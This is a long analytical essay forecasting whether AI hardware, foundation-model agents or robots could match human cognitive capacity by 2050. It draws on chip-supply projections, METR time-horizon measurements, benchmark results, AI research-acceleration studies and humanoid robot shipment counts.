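After 2027, Dean expected AI chips to use so much of the wafer supply that growth in production would fall to about 1.25-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.35 for better chips gives overall growth of about 1.7-fold a year, which would turn 100 million H100-equivalents into one per person in 2036. Even at this slower rate, if the cost of computing keeps falling as fast as Dean projects for 2023 to 2027, annual spending would have to rise from the $1 trillion he gives for 2027 to more than $7 trillion in 2036. So 2036 seems to be an early date rather than the most likely one.

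A pessimist might instead assume that investors lose enthusiasm and annual spending on chips stays at its 2026 level. Suppose that sales in 2026 follow the recent trend and reach about 29 million H100-equivalents, that chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective a year, and that each one lasts five years. The stock would still reach one H100-equivalent per person in about 2044. The date in the table's 1.3x column is later, 2048, because growth in that column slows from the end of 2025, before the rapid growth of 2026.

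The weak point in that calculation is the assumption about how quickly chips become more cost-effective. If they improved by only 15% a year, the crossover would be delayed until about 2057. If they stopped improving, the stock of chips would level off at about 146 million H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the brains' capacity. If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the crossover will probably come between the mid-2030s and the mid-2040s. It would come after 2050 only if spending stagnated for a long time and chip improvement slowed markedly, or if some disaster stopped the factories.

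### A projection of minds from the supply of chips

Shiller also starts from chips in one of his two approaches to counting digital minds. He projects the total computing capacity of AI chips, considers what share people might devote to digital minds, and converts that into a number of minds by assuming how much computing each one needs. His other approach starts from what people would want such minds for. Combining the two, he expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval that spans several orders of magnitude.

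These totals are compatible with the projections above. On the path that leads to a crossover in 2036, the world would have about 800 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2031. If a digital mind needed as much computing as a brain and ran all day, 300 million of them would use more than a third of that stock, a large share for one purpose. But a virtual friend used for one hour a day needs only a twenty-fourth of a chip, as long as other people can use the chip the rest of the time. Shiller concludes that a shortage of computing is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, partly because chip makers have kept up with demand for half a century. Demand and people's comfort with such systems would then matter more.

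He is fairly comfortable with his projections to 2030 but much less comfortable with later ones, since each five-year period depends on the one before. He also declines to model how AGI might change these trends, though he accepts that it could arrive within a few years.

### What the 2016 projection missed

*Global computing capacity* (AI Impacts, 2016) estimates the combined power of all the world's computers, including those not used for AI. AI Impacts divided annual spending on hardware, $300 billion to $1,500 billion, by the lowest price it knew of for computing, $3 for a billion FLOP/s, and multiplied the result by three on the assumption that hardware lasts three years. After some adjustments, it settled on 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2015. It rejected a much higher estimate by Vipul Naik because that much hardware would have cost at least 13% of the world's annual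 output.

AI Impacts estimated a growth rate by comparing its result with an inventory by Hilbert and Lopez, who had found about 2 × 10²⁰ instructions a second in 2007. The comparison implied growth of between 0% and 25% a year. The same inventory showed growth of 61% a year for general-purpose computers from 1986 to 2007, and 86% for specialised chips. AI Impacts found the sharp slowdown surprising and could not explain it.

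Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, then projected the world's stock of computing hardware forward at 25% a year and divided it by 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per brain, the median of the published estimates she had. On her most plausible assumptions, all that hardware would still be equivalent to fewer brains than the human population after fifty years. She warned readers not to trust a projection that long, but said she preferred sketchy projections to none.

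Ten years of 25% annual growth would have brought the world's entire computing stock to between 2 × 10²¹ and 1.4 × 10²² FLOP/s by the end of 2025. By then, AI chips alone had passed the top of that range. The projection did not account for the arrival of a single use for computing that could attract hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023 alone, an increase that nothing in the previous decade's hardware spending would have suggested.

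The price of computing fell too. AI Impacts put the 2015 price at $3 for a billion FLOP/s, so the computing power of one H100 would have cost $3 million that year. Epoch AI lists the chip at about $25,000. Some of that drop comes from the switch to less precise arithmetic, and some may reflect an error in the 2015 price, since AI Impacts has marked its page as out of date and possibly inaccurate even for 2015.

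The brain estimate distorted the projection as much as the growth rate did. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per brain, the chips sold by the end of 2025 equal only 20,000 brains. If Grace had used 10¹⁵ and changed nothing else, her crossover would have come between about 2054 and 2063. Her projection is a reason for caution about the 1.3x column, which similarly extends a low growth rate for decades. It also shows how a growth rate derived from two unreliable estimates of the stock can look like evidence of a trend.

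### Data centres in orbit

Nearly all of this hardware is still on Earth, and plans for data centres in orbit are the only near-term reason for a forecast to include the rest of the solar system. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025. The same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, under which it plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to put up to a million data-centre satellites into orbit.

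Data centres in space could draw on more solar power. In a suitable orbit, solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time, and Google says they can produce up to eight times as much energy as on the ground. The difficulties are launch costs, radiation, repairs, and heat, which a satellite can lose only by radiating it away. Google's researchers estimated that launch prices might fall below $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, and that launching a data centre could then cost about as much as powering one on the ground.

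If that happens, data centres in orbit could ease the limit on electricity, but not the limits on wafers, memory and packaging, because the chips would come from the same factories. They also wouldn't change which kind of mind leads, since a foundation model on a satellite still counts as a foundation-model system. The main practical risk for the forecast is that counting only data centres on the ground would miss part of the total. Epoch AI mostly avoids this by counting chips when they are sold.

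### Hardware that could think, and thinking

Many of today's AI chips do work that hardly resembles thinking, so one H100-equivalent per person would not mean that machines did half the world's thinking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading AI developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than 40% of the 16 million probably running. Other chips were used to select advertisements and posts for social media feeds, generate images, or run smaller companies' models. OpenAI, which had the most computing power of the five on the median estimates, used only about half of it to answer users and the rest for research and training.

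Capacity includes idle machines, so how people use the chips today would matter little if the same chips could later do skilled work. But peak FLOP/s leaves out memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI has built an index that includes both, and reports that by this index the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By this measure, the crossover table understates how fast useful capacity has been growing.

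Counting working hours also narrows the human lead. Suppose that software could do skilled work at a person's pace with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and that chips achieved 40% of their peak speed, the figure Dean assumes for training. The 20 million H100-equivalents could then do the equivalent of 192 million hours of human work a day. The world's population, working an average of four hours a day, would do about 33 billion. That is about 170 times as much, compared with 410 times in raw operations, because running 24 hours a day more than makes up for the chips' lower speed.

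The software is the largest unknown. Dean projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6% of its computing power. That is about one H100-equivalent per copy, or 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for each human-speed thinker. Carlsmith's central figure for the brain is 50 times higher. Dean measures speed by words produced per second, relies mostly on chips designed to run models, and says this part of his forecast depends heavily on the AI 2027 scenario. If software that efficient could run on all the chips sold by the end of 2025, those chips could supply 24 billion human-hours a day. On the same assumption, the 39 million H100-equivalents probably sold by September 2026 could supply about 47 billion, more than all the people in the world.

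## Assessing foundation-model systems

Of the artificial forms, only foundation-model systems already do skilled work on a large scale. The case for their holding most capacity in 2050 depends on four assumptions:

1. Training on broad data, followed by reinforcement learning, produces competence across nearly all cognitive work.
2. The systems can work reliably for days or months at a time.
3. They can keep learning after their developers release them.
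4. Their successors still do most of their thinking with a large neural network trained on broad data.

A forecaster can accept some of these four claims and doubt others. To illustrate, if each had an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%. Foundation-model systems could still hold the largest share of cognitive capacity if one claim were false, because a system that never learns on the job might still do a great deal of work.

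### How developers train and run them

A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Training first adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers then usually freeze the weights and release the model.

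Engineers turn a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as a code editor. The model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out.

Reinforcement learning needs a score, so it works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Training on such tasks has driven large gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may be ill-defined or take years to confirm. Much of the dispute about general competence is over how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check.

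### Evidence of general competence

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks. They then run an AI agent on each task six times and fit a curve of its success rate against the human time. The curve has the form

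chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It usually finishes them several times faster than the person does.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has since grown faster, and the best models now exceed the range that the test can measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

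The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a plausible systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

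A larger limitation is that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and general computer use. Time horizons there followed similar trends but differed in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

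In November 2026, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

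The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, which avoids the ceiling of any single test. Epoch AI estimates that the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds four times in five. By that rule, the time horizon is doubling about every four months. The index is still biased towards checkable tasks because the benchmarks behind it are.

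ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with something unfamiliar. Its turn-based games have no instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and the Provider Adapter is better for measuring what a model can do with the memory tools its maker designed.

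With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the world. But the result counts against the view that these models only repeat solutions from their training data. The evidence for general competence is now strong on tasks with clear goals and quick feedback, but weak on tasks where success depends on judgement.

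### Reliability over long jobs

A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work, and horizons shrink quickly as the required rate rises. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes. Putting those two values into the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. That figure is a rough extrapolation and not a literal estimate, since METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. But it shows that the model's horizon is far shorter than 12 hours at the reliability people expect of a colleague.

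One reply is that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so agents will reach higher reliability later. Another is that unreliable work can be useful if it is easy to check. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the person redoes every failure from scratch. If the agent succeeds half the time, the average human time falls to six hours. If checking takes six hours, the average rises to eleven, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

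Running an agent again on a task it failed doesn't always help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could help only with the mixed group. The agent lacked an ability it needed for the tasks it always failed.

Developers' own data show how agents perform on real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate for tasks half as long. Some of the gain may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing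 the code that serves models to users.

Naam draws a much less favourable conclusion from such data. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts implied.

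Part of the gap exists because the people METR timed were new to the tasks, and someone familiar with a project might finish up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a factor of three or four, and messier tasks probably explain some of that. Naam's finding is compatible with the rapid improvement on longer tasks, because agents can get much better at long assignments while still failing at many short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as not knowing how a team does things.

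### Learning after release

A new employee who is slow in the first month may be indispensable after two years, but a model with frozen weights doesn't develop this way. It can use material its developer gives it, but once that material is gone, it starts the next job from the same weights. For this reason, METR compares its time horizons with what a new hire or outside contractor could do, rather than an experienced employee. If models never overcome this limitation, they could do many separate tasks well and still be unable to take over the jobs those tasks belong to.

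To get around the problem, the system can keep notes and reread them, the developer can retrain the model every few months, or engineers can find a way to update the weights continuously without damaging older skills. Notes already help a great deal. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from retaining its reasoning and condensing its history. Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That was well above its best score under the Standard harness, so better memory mattered more than extra thinking for these games.

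But remembering what happened earlier in a game is much easier than gaining two years of experience. Notes work well for facts and rules but may work badly for skills that people can't put into words, just as a detailed manual doesn't make its reader a good violinist. Retraining can teach a model such skills and give them to every copy at once, which no human workforce can match. However, it is slow and requires data that a company's customers may not want to share. This assumption has the least evidence for or against it.

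### Whether AI can speed up its own development

If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, progress could speed itself up, a process called recursive self-improvement. The closest outside look at this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Its main result is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this.

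METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but that estimate is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

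Some of the speed-up may have other causes. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that people who look only at public models miss the strongest evidence. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but independent researchers can't test those models.

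Even a real doubling need not lead to a runaway process. A reader of an essay by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, pointed out the arithmetic. If half of researchers' time goes on work other than coding, and each unit of coding requires a unit of that other work, then even infinitely fast coding can only double output. More generally, if AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

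In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But if that gain applied to half of research work, the formula would give an overall speed-up of 1.8 times, close to what METR measured.

A survey at OpenAI suggests a similar number. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, and people often misjudge their own productivity, but the implied multiplier is much closer to 2 than to 12.

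For the process to sustain itself, AI would also have to take over the parts that remain slow, including choosing what to try. So far it has done this only a little. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some who worked on the initial training said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's agent, Codex. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

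A forecast for 2050 doesn't depend on self-sustaining acceleration, or even on progress continuing at its current pace. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing tenfold a year, but expects slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes, the 80% horizon would have to double about 13 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. One doubling every 22 months would achieve that by the end of 2050. Naam's objections are therefore much stronger against predictions for 2028 than against a forecast for 2050, unless weak judgement or the inability to learn on the job stops the doubling.

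### Language models and what comes after them

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching and acting in the world. He has also argued that a system that writes one word at a time becomes more likely to make an error as its answer gets longer. If each word has a chance e of going wrong, an answer of n words stays right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 words would be right less than 1% of the time.

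The calculation assumes that a system can't recover from a mistake, but coding agents can run their programs, see them fail and try again, which is how they complete tasks that take people hours. The argument about text has held up better, but it applies less and less to current systems, which also learn from images and from the results of their own actions. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize found that Astra built compact models of how unfamiliar objects behaved and used them to plan. LeCun could fairly answer that a small game with fixed rules is much easier to model than a kitchen.

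Even if LeCun is right about language models, the forecast might not change. He favours systems that learn to predict what will happen next in an abstract description of the world and plan with those predictions. A large network that learned to do this from a broad collection of video would still be a foundation-model system under the classification rule, and so would a model that updated its weights every night. The assumption that successors will keep the same basic design is therefore safer than it seems from the debate over language models.

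### Mistaking test scores for shares of work

Benchmark scores are often misread as shares of cognitive work. A system that scores 99.9% on a test of general intelligence may not be able to do 99.9% of what people do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the earlier example of language models that, by 2018, were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a perfect score may mean only that a test has become too easy.

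Even comparisons between models can mislead. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, rather than thirteen times.

The companies' internal figures need the same care. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Infobae notes that Claude performed none of the measured tasks fully autonomously.

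The human-hours unit weights tasks by working time, which gives a much lower figure than a headline score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents succeed on 90% of well-specified software tasks, which take up 5% of skilled working time. They succeed on 40% of other desk work, which takes up 45%, and on none of the remaining half. The headline score is 90%, but the agents can do only 22.5% of the work.

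Adoption data provide a check. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Even $45 billion is less than 0.05% of the world's annual output. Revenue understates the value of the work because competition keeps prices down, as Benjamin Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. It also leaves out work that the systems could do if customers asked. Even so, for machines to be doing a substantial part of the world's thinking, their true share would have to be hundreds of times larger than their revenue's share of output.

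Output data are useful for a similar reason, since they show whether more activity leads to more progress. Between May and October 2026, the amount of agent work per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour agent days per calendar day. But the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts progress on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14. The agent-work and progress figures cover different periods, and the latest agent work may not yet have affected finished models. Even so, the elevenfold increase in agent work clearly did not produce anything close to an elevenfold increase in progress.

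### What would have to fail

If foundation-model systems stayed poor at judgement, unreliable over long jobs and unable to learn after release, humans might still hold most cognitive capacity in 2050. Even then, these systems would be the largest artificial form unless another one overcame the same problems, because the other artificial forms do far less skilled work today.

The most important assumption is the last one, that successors will keep the same basic design. It could fail if robots gained most of their abilities through their own bodies and did more thinking than the data centres, or if uploads became cheap and numerous. It could also fail if somebody found a way to build capable minds without a large network trained on broad data. Foundation models might make that discovery themselves, and this becomes more likely as they get better at research. The new design would then have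 to be enough of an improvement for companies to abandon methods, software and chips refined over decades, and it would have to spread through most of the world's computing power before the end of 2050.

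## Assessing minds in robot bodies

Arguments for embodied minds often conflate two claims: that general intelligence can develop only in something with a body, and that robots will hold most of the world's cognitive capacity by 2050. Either could be true without the other. Even if intelligence needs a body to develop, most capacity could be in data centres, because a company could let a few thousand robots learn and then run copies of the result there. If intelligence doesn't need a body, robots could still hold most of the capacity if manufacturers built billions of them with a powerful chip in each.

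### Does intelligence need a body?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for giving AI a body in the 1980s and early 1990s. Many AI programs of the time reasoned about symbols that people had supplied, such as "block A is on block B". Brooks argued that this left out the hard part, turning a camera image into a description worth reasoning about. He also argued that reasoning is probably fairly simple for a creature that can already perceive and act in the world, because animals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve perception and movement, while language and formal reasoning appeared very recently. His own robots ran several simple behaviours side by side, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles, without a central model of their surroundings. Each behaviour linked sensors to motors.

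The roboticist Daniela Rus (2025), in *To Interact With the Real World AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence*, stresses learning that continues after training. In one of her experiments, drones had to find objects in unfamiliar circumstances, in winter or in a city. The only drone that succeeded used a "liquid network", which keeps adapting as it works. This result supports the value of continued learning but not the need for a body, since the drones that failed had bodies too.

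Moravec noticed in the 1980s that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but not one-year-olds at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and it still largely holds. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics AI company Physical Intelligence, points out that language models can solve olympiad mathematics problems but can't write down the answer with a pencil. Fortune (2025) reports that many humanoid robots struggle with stairs or a glass of water, though some can do backflips.

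The paradox counts against the claim that intelligence needs a body. If abstract thought had to grow out of physical skill, machines would have learned to pour water before they learned to prove theorems, but they learned to prove theorems first. A defender of embodiment can reply that language models learn from text written by people with bodies. That is true, but it implies that a machine can get the benefits of a body from other people's writing. The defender could also argue that foundation models still lack abilities such as good judgement and learning on the job, which might require long experience of acting and seeing the consequences. However, software agents can get some of that experience without a body.

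Scarce training data may be the main reason robots' physical skill lags behind, but it can't be the only one. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, notes that robot datasets have been several orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train language models. Yet the largest robot datasets now hold about 20,000 hours, roughly the time a child spends awake in the first five years, and *Physical Learning for Robotics* (Posa, 2025) says robots still can't match a toddler's dexterity.

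Progress has nevertheless surprised people who know the field. Benjie Holson designed household challenges for robots that he thought would require advances such as a sense of touch. He told Scientific American that robots completed almost all of them within three months, and that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and cameras could do.

An AI system can learn about the physical world from video without acting in it. A world model predicts how a scene will change, and developers can train one largely on recordings of other bodies. Kadam and Parsa describe DreamZero, which started as a video generator and then learned from about 500 hours of robot data. Its developers report that it made more than twice as much progress on unfamiliar tasks as the best models built on language and still images. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a robot that tested its plans in a learned world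 model scored 70 and 60 on new tasks, compared with 10 and 10 for a planner without one.

Both systems still needed some training data from a robot. When Physical Intelligence varied the training data for an earlier model, π0.5, data from other robots and other homes helped it considerably in unfamiliar houses. Adding web data mainly helped it with unfamiliar objects and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. Experience in a body therefore seems to matter for handling objects, but there is little evidence that mathematics, programming or planning depends on it.

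Even if general intelligence did need a body, embodied minds' share of cognitive capacity might not rise much. Copies of these minds that moved to a data centre to do desk work would no longer act through a robot, so they would count as foundation-model systems, or as artificial alien minds if their design was unfamiliar enough.

### How a robot decides what to do

Most of the leading robot controllers are vision-language-action models. Developers take a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further to produce movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how Physical Intelligence's model of that name works:

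1. A high-level model turns an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into the next step, perhaps "open the fridge door". A person can also supply the steps.
2. An image generator can then draw what the robot's cameras should see when the step is finished. It draws a new picture when the step changes, or after four seconds.
3. The main model takes in the instruction, the picture, recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a sequence of 50 movements.
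4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements while the model prepares the next sequence. Most of the company's robots make 50 movements a second, so they get a new plan every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

Much of the training data for robot models comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the session. Physical Intelligence's first robot model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of this data. Teleoperation is slow and expensive, so developers also use other sources. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 learned from 20,000 hours of first-person video of people, and Qwen-VLA learned from 7.2 million simulated attempts.

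Robots can also learn from their own attempts, including bad ones. Ai and colleagues label each recording with its speed, its mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5, then always prompt the trained model for quality 5. In a laundry-folding experiment, the model kept improving as they added lower-quality recordings with these labels, but adding the recordings without labels could make it worse.

A robot's computation often happens outside its body. Kadam and Parsa found that the main models run on a desktop or data-centre graphics card or on cloud chips, and that the robot's own computer does at most a small part of the work. Running a model remotely adds little delay. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to plan a sequence of actions on board and 86 over Wi-Fi. A navigation system that keeps a small model on the robot can tolerate six-second delays from the large remote one.

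*The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026), a blog post, quotes a co-founder of Physical Intelligence as saying that a data centre runs the model in almost all of the company's robot evaluations. In October 2026 the company began offering this arrangement to customers with their own robots. But robots don't have to depend on a data centre. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a model that produces 32 outputs a second on one gaming graphics card and uses less than a gigabyte of its memory.

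Cloud control lets a small robot use a very large model. It also lets robots share chips, since a robot needs almost none while it charges. On-board control keeps working when the connection fails. By 2050 many robots will probably combine the two.

### Success on unfamiliar tasks

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7, a robot-control model, often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training. On new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them, it succeeds 60–80% of the time. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which its developer had collected no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert teleoperators who had also never folded shirts with those arms.

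Physical Intelligence's web article *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. Given only that instruction, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company later searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer. The company was testing its own model, and it is hard to establish what is new to a model with so much training data.

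Other researchers have measured lower success rates, mostly with older models. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 averaged 24% on unseen tasks. *LM-X* (2026) compares three models on seven real tasks with four kinds of robot, after giving each model the same demonstrations of the tasks. π0.5 succeeded 36.4% of the time, GR00T N1.7 50.7%, and LM-X, the researchers' own model, 73.5%.

High benchmark scores can hide this weakness. Kadam and Parsa describe tests on LIBERO, the most widely used simulated benchmark, on which π0 and another model, OpenVLA, had scored above 90%. When researchers moved the objects slightly, both models' scores fell to zero. π0.5 did somewhat better with moved objects, scoring 38% on one set of tasks. In a separate study, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting position cut success from about 95% to under 30%.

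A robot that fails one time in five needs somebody to step in. One of Physical Intelligence's customers, which uses robots to pack orders, reports that they work faster with each new model, but it still employs a remote team to intervene. As long as robots need this help, anyone who judges by the number of robots will overestimate how much independent thinking they do.

### How many robots there are

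The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publishes the main official counts of robots. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots that year, and manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use. Any reprogrammable arm that moves in at least three axes can count as an industrial robot, so the 5 million include machines that repeat fixed movements and do almost no thinking.

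Humanoids are much rarer. Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) reports that the consultancy Omdia estimated shipments of about 13,000 in 2025, with Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipping between 150 and 500.

Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), Counterpoint Research over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026), and IDC nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone (Liao, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Differences in definition may explain part of the gap. The manufacturer Unitree objects to counting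 robots that have a human-shaped torso but move on wheels, many of which come from its rival AgiBot.

The firms also seem to disagree about what the robots do. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses account for more than 70% of shipments. Counterpoint's breakdown, reported in El Diario's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), is 33.6% entertainment, 27% research and data collection, 19% guiding visitors, 12.8% manufacturing and 4.9% logistics. The two are compatible if "commercial" includes entertainment, because Counterpoint's categories other than research and data collection total 70.3%.

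Roughly 38,000 humanoid robots shipped from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, based on Omdia and IDC figures. If each had the computing power of an H100, together they would equal about 0.1% of the 39 million H100-equivalents probably sold by September 2026.

Shipment forecasts are claims by firms that sell market research. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of half a million humanoids a year by 2030. Even if it is right, shipments would have to grow by about 37% a year for another two decades to put a billion in use by 2050, assuming each robot lasts ten years. Factories would then be making roughly 280 million humanoids a year, about 470 times the number of industrial robots installed in 2025. Other kinds of robot could make up part of the billion.

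### What a billion robots would add

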